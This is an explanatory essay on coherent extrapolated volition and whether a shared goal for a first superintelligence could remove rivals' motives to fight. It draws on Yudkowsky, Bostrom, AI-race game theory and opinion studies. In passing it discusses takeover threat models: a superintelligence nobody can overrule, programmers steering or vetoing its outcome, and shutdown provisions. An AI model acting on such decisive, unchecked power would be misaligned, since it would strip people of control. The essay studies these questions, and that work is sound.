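# Coherent extrapolated volition and the aim of giving no one a reason to fight over a superintelligence's goals

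## What is the initial dynamic, and what would count as a motive to fight over it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had matured together, so far as their wishes would then agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Whoever writes the goals of the first superintelligence may settle a great deal for everyone else, which gives everyone else a reason to interfere. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to choose goals that would not give them that reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated and defended this requirement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

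### From a wish to a volition

Yudkowsky starts with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what someone would choose under better conditions, which for Fred means only knowing which box holds the diamond.

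On harder questions, the prediction is further from the actual Fred. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". It is short if Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the answer, and long if today's Fred would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also uses "spread" for unpredictability and "muddle" for self-contradiction, and he trusts an extrapolation less as any of the three increases.

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a string of clauses that he admits are poetic. "Knew more" covers the diamond case. "Thought faster" covers what a person would realize with another week to think or a better brain. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan,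 so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires a model of how people influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

The other clauses govern how the process combines billions of volitions. The extrapolation diverges where humanity's course depends on decisions people have yet to make, and there the machine should leave the options open. It may act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward a particular result. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude desires they would not want the process to count. "Interpreted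 as we wish that interpreted" lets the process rewrite or replace itself.

### Why the dynamic is only initial

"Dynamic" is Yudkowsky's word for the procedure that takes knowledge of people's minds as input and outputs a volition. He calls CEV an initial dynamic because he does not expect it to last. Its purpose, he writes, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want." Programmers have to start from some working definition of what people want, but running CEV may show that humanity would want a different procedure. The successor might be a better extrapolator, a legislature, a constitution, or something unlike an AI.

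Yudkowsky starts from the collective volition of everyone now alive, which is itself a disputed choice, rather than giving each person a separate machine. He does so because only the collective version is reversible. Humanity's joint volition could decide to split the world into private domains, but separate individual processes could not redesign the rules between them, so the programmers' mistakes in those rules would be permanent. He leaves a bill of rights out of the starting code for a similar reason, since he expects to get some of the rights wrong. If people's volitions turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop visibly and safely.

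Yudkowsky began to doubt the coherence requirement while he was still writing the essay. If the starting process requires broad agreement for every change, it also requires agreement for changes to itself, which could make the programmers' first draft permanent. He therefore treated the coherence rules as features that a later system might adopt, but left both his original and revised positions in the essay.

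Yudkowsky gives seven motives for the design: to defend humans, their future and humane nature; to encapsulate moral growth; to spare humankind endless regret over the programmers' choices; to avoid hijacking its destiny; to avoid creating "a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic"; to keep humankind ultimately in charge of itself; and to help people. The motive about fighting concerns only people alive now and the code that the machine starts with. It is not a promise that everyone will like the result. The starting code still matters even though it can replace itself. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions of volition might replace themselves with different final ones, each the best by its own standard.

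### One project, one future

People have a reason to fight over a superintelligence's starting code only if that code determines what happens later. Yudkowsky assumes that it does, because in his scenario one project launches a superintelligence before anyone else and nobody can overrule it afterwards. If several AIs of similar strength existed, each group could back its own, and controlling any one of them would be worth much less.

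The political scientist James Fearon doubts the military side of this assumption in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, but Fearon also uses the term for superintelligence. He argues that a country with submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads could still retaliate, because a disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once, without a realistic test beforehand. He makes an exception for an AI capable of effective, targeted mind control. The superintelligence Yudkowsky describes probably falls within that exception, so he and Fearon seem to disagree less about deterrence than about how far the first superintelligence would exceed human ability.

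Belief in decisive control may be enough to motivate a fight. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough is a fantasy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumption of decisive advantage to argue against racing. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race toward it raises the risk of war between great powers. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racers may overestimate the benefits of winning.

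Yudkowsky no longer proposes CEV for the first powerful AI. His article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the website Arbital, restates it as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider every argument as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control, to whatever extent most of them would want the same things. He judges this far too hard for a first attempt because the mission is open-ended, the definition is recursive, and even a phrase like "know more" depends on value judgments that someone would have to teach the machine. He would first build a "Task AGI", a system for some limited job that removes the immediate danger. Rival parties could agree on CEV in advance as a target to attempt later. This shifts the potential fight to who controls the Task AGI in the meantime, since they would have great power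 and a promise to keep. Yudkowsky therefore wants commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to hold later developers to that plan.

### When fighting pays

Yudkowsky never specifies whether "fight" means war, sabotage, lobbying or a reckless sprint to finish first. A comparison from the study of war covers all of them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and a bargain could leave both better off, and set the expected result of war against the settlements available. Applied to a superintelligence's goals, a group has a motive to fight if

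(chance of winning × value of its own design) + (chance of losing × value of the rival's design) − cost of fighting > value of accepting what is on offer.

In an example with invented numbers, a group values its own design at 100, its rival's at 0 and a shared design at 60. It has an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight itself would do it harm equal to 10, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40. The group would therefore fight if the rival offered only its own design, but would accept the shared design. It would reject the shared design and fight only if its chance of winning, p, exceeded 0.7, where 100p − 10 = 60.

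That threshold moves a good deal when one number changes and the others stay put:

| Change to the illustration | The group fights the shared design if its chance of winning exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 |
| Shared design worth 45 | 0.55 |
| Own design worth 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Rival's design worth −100 | 0.85 |
| Fighting costs 50 | No chance is high enough |

A group that dreads its rival's design, as in the row for a hated rival, has more to lose by gambling away a tolerable compromise, even though it will fight harder against that design itself. The danger comes from a group that values its own design enormously, because even a slim chance of winning then justifies a fight.

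Each group decides whether to fight based on what it believes its chance of winning is. Two rivals who agree about the odds cannot both have a chance above 0.7, but two overconfident rivals can both think they do. The group may also suspect that the builder will promise the shared design and then run its own. In that case, with the original numbers, the offer is better than fighting only if the group thinks the chance that the builder is honest is above two thirds. In these terms, Bostrom's case for CEV is that many groups at once would rate it well above the gamble of fighting.

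### Racing as a way of fighting

A team that fears a rival's design can hurry to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

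A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

The algebra is shortest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a sliver ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. Against this, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. The model has two further versions, one where each team knows its own capability and one where everybody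 knows everybody's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, as does a higher μ, which means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. Adding teams usually increases the risk, although it can reduce it when knowledge is private and μ is high. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown.

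If every team meant to run the same initial dynamic, each would lose little from a rival's success, so enmity (e) would fall. But the racing model does not test CEV, because its teams have no designs to compare and nothing to bargain over, and the modellers choose the level of enmity. Even in the model, low enmity does not remove all the risk. In the version with private knowledge, two teams at μ = 1 still face a one-in-three chance of disaster as e approaches zero, because their scores are so close that a tiny cut in safety greatly raises a team's chance of winning.

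*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two states that either pause or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. It replaces enmity with a "winner's advantage" W and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas imply that a state will join a rival's pause once the harm from catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but will pause against a racing rival only once the harm is about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. At W = 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller winner's advantage therefore makes restraint easier, but the outcome still depends on trust over a wide range.

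Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes the danger from racing labs to two causes, the contest for commercial leadership and the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, against 4.1 percent under a common rule on speed. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of that gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent, and the contest's share falls to 44 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed. Because the prize in Gan's model is commercial, agreement on a superintelligence's final goals would leave it as attractive as before. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market firms race even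 when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

The finding about ignorance has held up less well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. They find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose only once, so they can't make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. The newer model seems a better guide to a contest that runs over years.

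People may also race for reasons that have little to do with the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a two-player game in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves carried a growing private risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' measured attitudes to risk made a significant difference to how often they played unsafe. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. The game involved no dispute about what an AI should do, so some of the pressure to take unsafe steps probably comes from simply being in a race.

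## Why would rival groups accept the same initial dynamic?

A shared design can ease a race only to the extent that the groups are competing over the design, and only if groups with opposed values would settle for it. Yudkowsky argues that they would, starting with the person least likely to agree.

### Advice with the names removed

Dennis, a character in Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that he should own the world outright and calls any other arrangement unfair. Yudkowsky asks the bystander who brought Dennis up whether the programmers should listen to him, instead of trying to persuade Dennis himself. The bystander may be just as selfish and want to answer "give the world to me". But Yudkowsky says he will delete the bystander's own name from any advice before reading it, leaving "give the world to whoever claims it", which helps Dennis just as much. A selfish bystander therefore does better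 to recommend that the programmers ignore all such claims. Yudkowsky remarks that people had only ever raised this objection on Dennis's behalf, never to claim the world for themselves.

This gives everyone else a reason to side against Dennis, but he still has no reason to back down. If he writes the code himself, nobody is there to delete his name. The rule also rules out only names, so it would allow "Give the world to the followers of the true religion", which a believer could offer as general advice.

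People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that they would fail technically, as most careless teams would, and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagines a far less likely team that has solved the technical problems and fears its own mistakes. Its members keep all of al-Qaeda's morals. They would reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men, but they dread that future Muslim scholars will look at their AI and scream in horror.

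"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes a group of al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence. One of them asks what advice would keep even an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were writing one. He says the group should follow that advice too, since they are also sinners. A colleague suggests telling the man to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. The first programmer replies that the man would never take that advice, and that he might misread the Qur'an. They need advice that could rescue a person from deep errors he doesn't know he is making. To persuade the man to accept it, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

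Yudkowsky then puts himself in the atheist's place and works out what the terrorists would tell him. They would say not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and had grown up further alongside the rest of humanity. They would still fear his biases, so they would want him to include other people, and since he would refuse to include only Muslims, they would settle for the whole world. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough that, they believe, everyone would accept Islam. Beyond that distance, where today's people could no longer understand the result, both sides would let the extrapolated volitions decide how much further to go. The main parts of CEV thus come from advice that each side would give the other.

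Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this settles the matter. He sets aside the Dennises and the teams without moral caution, and asks whether the remaining projects, which would prefer not to give people a motive to fight, would still have something to fight over. "This is an interesting question, and I honestly don't know," he writes. He knew of at most one project that met the standard, so he had no pair to compare. He guessed that two such projects would agree that they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and could agree not to care as long as they didn't know. This answer depends largely on which projects he includes, because those that meet the standard are the ones least likely to fight anyway.

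Yudkowsky also doubts that a faction could find anything to fight for in the starting code. The code would contain mathematical choices and training procedures, with no mention of Democrats, Republicans or who owns Alsace-Lorraine. Some random seed might make you ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which one, so nobody can fight for it. This argument seems right for seeds, but it is much less convincing for a choice such as how far to extrapolate, because the terrorists in his own example had a firm opinion about that.

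### An equal share, and the hope of winning everything

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives two reasons to expect wide support for CEV. The first is that it distributes influence equally. The programmers and their sponsors decide to build it and determine how the extrapolation works, but their wishes count for no more in the result than anyone else's, so it matters less who builds a superintelligence first. Bostrom cares about this partly because conflict does direct harm and partly because it hinders cooperation on safety.

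His second ground, which he considers deeper, is that many groups can each hope for total victory. He imagines a debate between an Afghan member of the Taliban and a Swedish member of a humanist association. One's utopia may be the other's dystopia, and both would be unhappy with compromises such as letting girls go to school only up to ninth grade, or educating Swedish girls but not Afghan ones. Yet both might endorse letting humanity's CEV decide. The Taliban member is convinced that his religion is true and that there are good grounds for believing it, so he can expect humankind to accept it once people are less prejudiced, have spent more time on scripture, understand the world better and have lost their irrational rebelliousness and cowardice. The humanist expects the same conditions to lead everyone to her principles.

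An equal share appeals to those who would otherwise have little say, but a leading laboratory would have to give up a great deal of influence to accept it. The hope of vindication could appeal even to the leader, if it is confident that the best arguments support its values.

### Agreeing on a method

Yudkowsky's Arbital article makes a similar point with two physicists. Millikan believes an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, which is about right, and the fictional Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI built with the other's figure, and neither wants a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. They could still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass. Yudkowsky adds that they would agree more easily before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer.

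The physicists are asking the same question, and it has one answer, which gives them an advantage over the Taliban member and the Humanist. Yudkowsky concedes that people probably do not all have the same implicit moral questions, so Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. His argument for that case relies on a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to pick it. Alice would like the AI to follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, but she needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who will back her only if they think her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. Before anyone has computed the volitions, she has little evidence of this to offer them, so Yudkowsky asks why they should not all settle on extrapolating everyone.

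If Alice, Carol and Evelyn share a religion, they have some reason to expect their volitions to agree, and could settle on extrapolating only believers. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that giving equal weight to every living person is only one option. Others might propose equal weight for every creature that a machine could extrapolate, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weights based on people's current influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point. Equal weight for the living is simple to state, which helps, but people who expect to do better under another rule can state that rule just as easily.

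### How much hope is enough?

In the earlier illustration, a group valued its own design at 100, its rival's at 0 and a shared design at 60, and an evenly matched fight was worth 40 to it. Hope could account for the 60. If the group gives itself a 0.5 chance of vindication, worth 100, and values the alternative at 20, the shared design is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. The alternative gets 20 and not 0 on the assumption that a process which counts everyone would spare the losers something. With the other numbers unchanged, the group's confidence affects its choice as follows:

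| Group's chance of vindication | Value of the shared design | The group fights if its chance of winning exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 92 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.30 |

The Taliban member and the Humanist cannot both be right, so their actual chances of being vindicated add up to at most 1. If each believes their own chance is 0.9, both will gladly accept CEV, and at least one of them will be disappointed. Overconfidence that their views will be vindicated makes them more likely to agree to CEV, whereas overconfidence about winning a war would make them more likely to fight.

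The hope of being vindicated gives groups that never expected to convert anyone little reason to accept a shared design. A small community may love its way of life without supposing that outsiders would adopt it after enough reflection. If its chance of vindication is 0.1, the shared design is worth less to it than an even fight. Such a group needs assurance that the machine will leave it alone.

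In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) measured a belief related to this hope, that other people will come to share one's own views. They asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and for forecasts of what others would think one to twenty years later. Depending on the topic, between 64 and 91 percent expected opinion to move their way, when chance would give about half. Opposing sides were not always equally hopeful. Among people who wanted easier access to abortion, 91 percent expected support for that position to grow, but 47 percent of those who wanted access to be harder also expected support for easier access to grow.

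In another study, with 602 participants, Trump supporters estimated that 49 percent of their fellow survey-takers supported him at the time and that 57 percent would a year later. His detractors estimated 37 percent and 29 percent, so the gap grew from 12 points to 28. A similar difference appeared when the researchers offered money for accurate forecasts. A third study recruited 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Of these, 62 percent thought that most of their compatriots would share their political leaning in 20 years, compared with the third expected by chance. The figure ranged from 73 percent in Japan to 45 percent in the Netherlands, where the effect was not statistically significant.

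Two of the other findings bear more directly on Bostrom's argument. The researchers assigned 277 people to write about why a sensible person might prefer either their own phone's operating system or the rival one. Those who wrote about their own system saw their preference as more objective, and 85 percent of them expected their system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 percent of the other group. People who regard their values as objectively true may therefore be the most willing to trust the extrapolation. A field experiment used 660,542 fundraising e-mails to Democratic supporters, half describing their candidate for governor of Florida as ahead in a poll and half describing him as behind. The first message brought in 145 donors and the second 196, so expecting to win seems to make people a little less willing to fund a contest.

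None of these studies tested CEV. Rogers, Moore and Norton asked about real future opinion, which depends on campaigns and fashion as well as good reasons, and nobody had to risk anything permanent on their answer. The results make it plausible that many people would think their views more likely than not to be vindicated, but they don't show whether a government would give up a lead in AI because of that belief.

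Groups may also lose hope that CEV would favor their views once they hear from its supporters. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one supporter expects the CEVs of a Catholic and a utilitarian to agree, because Catholicism would not survive the reflection. A Catholic who finds that forecast credible has less reason to accept CEV.

### Looking at the answer

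Once a group learns that the extrapolation has gone against it, it has no chance of vindication. The shared design is then worth 20 to it and an even fight is worth 40, so it does better by fighting. The agreement therefore depends on no group knowing the result while it can still act on it. But a careful engineer would want to check the result before starting a machine that nobody can stop.

Yudkowsky sees reasons both for and against letting people today veto the outcome. His general safety rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 would have found much to hate in the America of 2000, and he thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Something in a good future is bound to horrify us too. He suggests that one solution might be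 a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome once and answer only yes or no. He was not sure that a finished theory would call for one.

In his view, the programmers may switch the process off but must not steer it. If it fails, they may try another definition of volition, but should try no more than about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4. He would urge the al-Qaeda programmers to be especially careful about how they check the outcome. He does not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist, and would rather they "think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle." This is uncomfortable to ask of a partner, because their cooperation would depend on a hope that he expects to be false.

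The Arbital article describes the same dilemma with ancient Greeks. If they had written a superintelligence's values directly, they would have chosen glorious death in battle. Suppose they are wise enough to write a CEV instead. If they look at the result, they see a future without glorious deaths and are strongly tempted to overrule it. If they refuse to look, a mistake in their code may go unnoticed and turn the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky again suggests a single volunteer who can only approve or stop the process, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

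Rival groups would still care who that volunteer was. Suppose the judge would stop every outcome that vindicated the group with a 0.5 chance of vindication. If a stop returns that group to a fight worth 40, accepting the dynamic is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30, so the group would rather fight at once. Even a judge who can only say yes or no can make one side prefer fighting to accepting, so the parties would have to agree on the judge as well as the dynamic.

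### If values do not converge

Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that people get along because they would agree if they reflected enough. In their view, some disagreements about values are deep and lasting, and do not come from misunderstanding. They argue that societies hold together because they have courts, legislatures and customs for managing conflict, whether or not their members would agree if they knew better. Losers put up with a decision because they regard the system as legitimate or because they cannot escape it.

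Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticize CEV directly in *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, which likens a society to a patchwork that people keep adding to and altering. They trace much thinking about AI alignment, including Yudkowsky's essay, to an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the belief that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. They consider this axiom optional and doubtful, and point to disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. They warn that imposing one vision could become coercive and provoke resistance, which would defeat the purpose of a design meant to prevent fights.

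They also question the method that the two physicists shared so easily. Communities differ over what makes an argument good. Some defer to experiment, others to sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Bostrom's Taliban member accepts CEV because he assumes that better thinking includes more study of scripture. If the programmers' idea of better thinking leaves that out, he has reason to object before any extrapolation begins. The dispute over values then becomes a dispute over how to define "knew more" and "thought faster".

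The axiom overstates Yudkowsky's view. He calls it "quite unlikely" that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find, but he gives reasons to expect some agreement. He argues that people often disagree because they have the facts wrong, have reasoned badly, or have impulses they would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians want opposite things for each other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, add up. Still, he says that the dynamic doesn't force agreement and that "humanity wants nothing coherent" is a possible result. *Bounded Morality* (2026) gives his first reason some theoretical support by arguing that people with the same underlying values can disagree because they use their limited reasoning differently, some considering more of those affected and others following the consequences further.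 This explains how some disagreements could be errors, but it doesn't show how many are.

The evidence that Leibo and colleagues cite is similarly limited because it concerns actual people with somewhat more schooling or information, and no experiment can put people in the conditions that CEV describes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

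CEV's defenders can reply that it needs no such endpoint, because it acts only where wishes cohere. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) calls it a misconception that CEV requires everyone to agree about everything, and notes that two people who each want an apple have no dispute if there are two apples. Bostrom compares CEV to a cook who knows that cultures have different favorite dishes but that nobody wants poison. The machine would likewise prevent what nobody wants and leave people's differing preferences alone.

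This reply helps the small community that expects no converts, but it weakens the promise of total victory that was meant to persuade the Taliban member and the Humanist. It also depends on the coherence rules that Yudkowsky came to doubt. He thought a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the dynamic outright, which is less reassuring to a minority.

Even with the rules in place, leaving a question alone is not neutral between the parties. If extrapolated humanity stays divided over whether girls should go to school, the machine does not intervene, and presumably whoever governs Afghanistan at the time decides. The Taliban member could accept that result more easily than the Humanist could.

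## What reasons to fight would remain?

Bostrom thinks CEV gives people less to fight over than many alternatives, but says it does "not entirely eliminate motives for conflict." Some people would want more than an equal share, others would fear what the rest of humanity might choose, and rival builders might not trust one another's machines.

### Keeping other people out

A selfish person, group or nation could enlarge its share of the future by leaving others out of the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the machine counts. A small project has much more to gain from this than a broad coalition. If a project extrapolates only 1 percent of humanity, each member gets a hundred times the share they would get if everyone were included. If it extrapolates 90 percent, each gets only about 11 percent more. Bostrom points out that a collaboration that included 90 percent of people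 could bring everyone else up to its members' level by giving up at most a tenth of what they hold.

Bostrom expects people to rationalize such a power grab with moral arguments, such as the claim that whoever pays for the AI deserves to own the outcome. He thinks this claim is probably false, because the project that launches the first superintelligence endangers everybody on the planet, including people who never agreed to the risk. In his view, the project owes them so much compensation that only a stake in the benefits would be enough. Contributors might still deserve some special reward, short of near-exclusive control. CEV could grant one without giving them extra weight in the extrapolation, if extrapolated humanity believed in rewarding people who deserve it.

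The compensation argument supports giving people a share of the wealth more clearly than it supports giving them a say over the machine's goals. A sponsor could offer everyone on Earth a fortune and still choose the goals alone. The argument also gives a government that simply wants a larger share no reason to stop fighting.

Bostrom offers such people an argument from self-interest. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. In the earlier illustration, a group that got nearly everything it wanted from the shared design, and so valued it at 90 or more, would not gain by fighting, whatever its odds of winning.

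Bostrom points out that abundance wouldn't satisfy everyone who cares about rank, because they can't all come first. He adds that future technology might keep vast wealth appealing by letting people buy longer lives or greater mental capacity. But he guesses that most people would still choose a certain 2,000 extra years of life over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble is worth 3,000 years on average.

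The argument works least well on some altruists, who may therefore be the most dangerous holdouts. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy lives values a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. The Arbital commenter who doubted Yudkowsky's Schelling point makes the related objection that growing wealth can satisfy people who want happy, normal lives, but many people also have wishes for the world at large, which compete because fulfilling any of them uses resources.

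### Giving up a lead

The same commenter asks why anyone trying to prevent conflict would start from equal weights. To the commenter, the obvious method is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights instead take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which "does not seem like the most natural recipe for eliminating conflict."

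With the earlier numbers, a group with a 0.8 chance of winning expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting and only 60 from accepting the shared design. Equal weights are therefore least likely to satisfy the group most able to build a superintelligence.

Negotiation might never produce equal weights. The negotiators would probably be a few heads of state and company executives, and it is hard to think of a past bargain in which such people agreed to count everyone in the world equally. Even democracies rarely put major decisions to a direct vote, and they don't hold referendums on nuclear strategy. Governments have had an economic reason to empower their citizens because their work was valuable, but that reason would weaken if machines did the work. A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* predicts that the proposal will almost certainly never be carried out, because power politics, economics and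 Darwinian selection decide what happens, and moral philosophers have only limited influence on these forces.

Defenders of equal weights can answer that haggling is dangerous. Once the parties allow one exception, everyone has a case for another, and they may race while they argue. Outsiders can also check a simple rule in the machine's instructions more easily than a long list of negotiated weights. Anyone who expects a race to end in disaster should prefer almost any reasonable allocation to a fight. But this supports quick agreement more than it supports equality, because it gives the weak as much reason to accept an unequal deal as it gives the strong to accept an equal one.

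Bostrom discusses "incentive wrapping" as one way to reward the leader for its cooperation. The builders write special rewards for contributors into the AI's goal, for example by giving the contributors' volitions extra weight. They could leave the details to the superintelligence and tell it to reward programmers according to how much they could reasonably have been expected beforehand to raise the project's chance of success. They could even extend the scheme to everyone and give each person what they deserve.

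Suppose the extra weight is a reserved part of the future, and that value rises in proportion to the part a group controls. If the leader's own design governs a quarter and the shared design governs the rest, the leader gets 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70, which matches what it expects from fighting. Its rival values the leader's design at 0 and so gets 0.75 × 60 = 45, well above the 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 it could expect from a fight, so both can accept. But if each believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning, both will ask for a quarter. Each would then get 0.25 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, less than the 60 it would get if neither had extra weight.

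The bonus also changes the AI's goal, because giving some people extra weight only approximates humanity's CEV. Bostrom thinks an ethical project should reserve at most a modest portion for contributors, and compares reserving more to running a charity that spends 90 percent of its income on fundraisers' bonuses and advertising. He is also reluctant to give up equal shares because they are a natural point of agreement.

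An early agreement might need a smaller bonus, because every project has some reason to insure itself against losing while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The closer the frontrunner gets to succeeding, the less reason it has to share. Bostrom therefore suggests early commitments such as a "windfall clause," under which a firm would distribute any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars to all of humanity. Almost no firm expects to reach that threshold, so the expected cost of signing is low. The clause covers only money, though, so a firm could honor it and still choose the superintelligence's goals by itself.

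### What everyone else might want

Some people would want to exclude others from the extrapolation out of fear. Bostrom considers the argument that large parts of humanity have base or evil preferences, and that including them could produce a dystopia. He grants that a person may not want the future to depend on the goodness of most people. But he replies that excluding people doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that those quickest to exclude others may have more evil in them than most.

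On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a severe version of the problem. Fred is paying for a CEV project, Grace is working on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. Suppose that 90 percent of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation, would choose a world where they had rights themselves but could own and hurt artificial people, and would value this so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outweigh them.

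Fred, Grace and Evelyn can still prevent this outcome, and the usual reasons for sharing control no longer apply. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to the artificial people. The majority never backed the project, so the three have no support from it to betray or lose. They also can't defer to the process as wiser, because by their own standards it isn't.

Yudkowsky suggests a process in three stages:

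1. The machine extrapolates everyone's volition. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by their contributions, and lets their joint volition vote yes or no on the result. It runs the result if they approve.
2. If they refuse, the machine extrapolates everyone again but discards any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not care about others or bother to extrapolate them. The contributors vote on this fallback too.
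3. If they refuse again, the machine shuts down safely and people rethink what to do.

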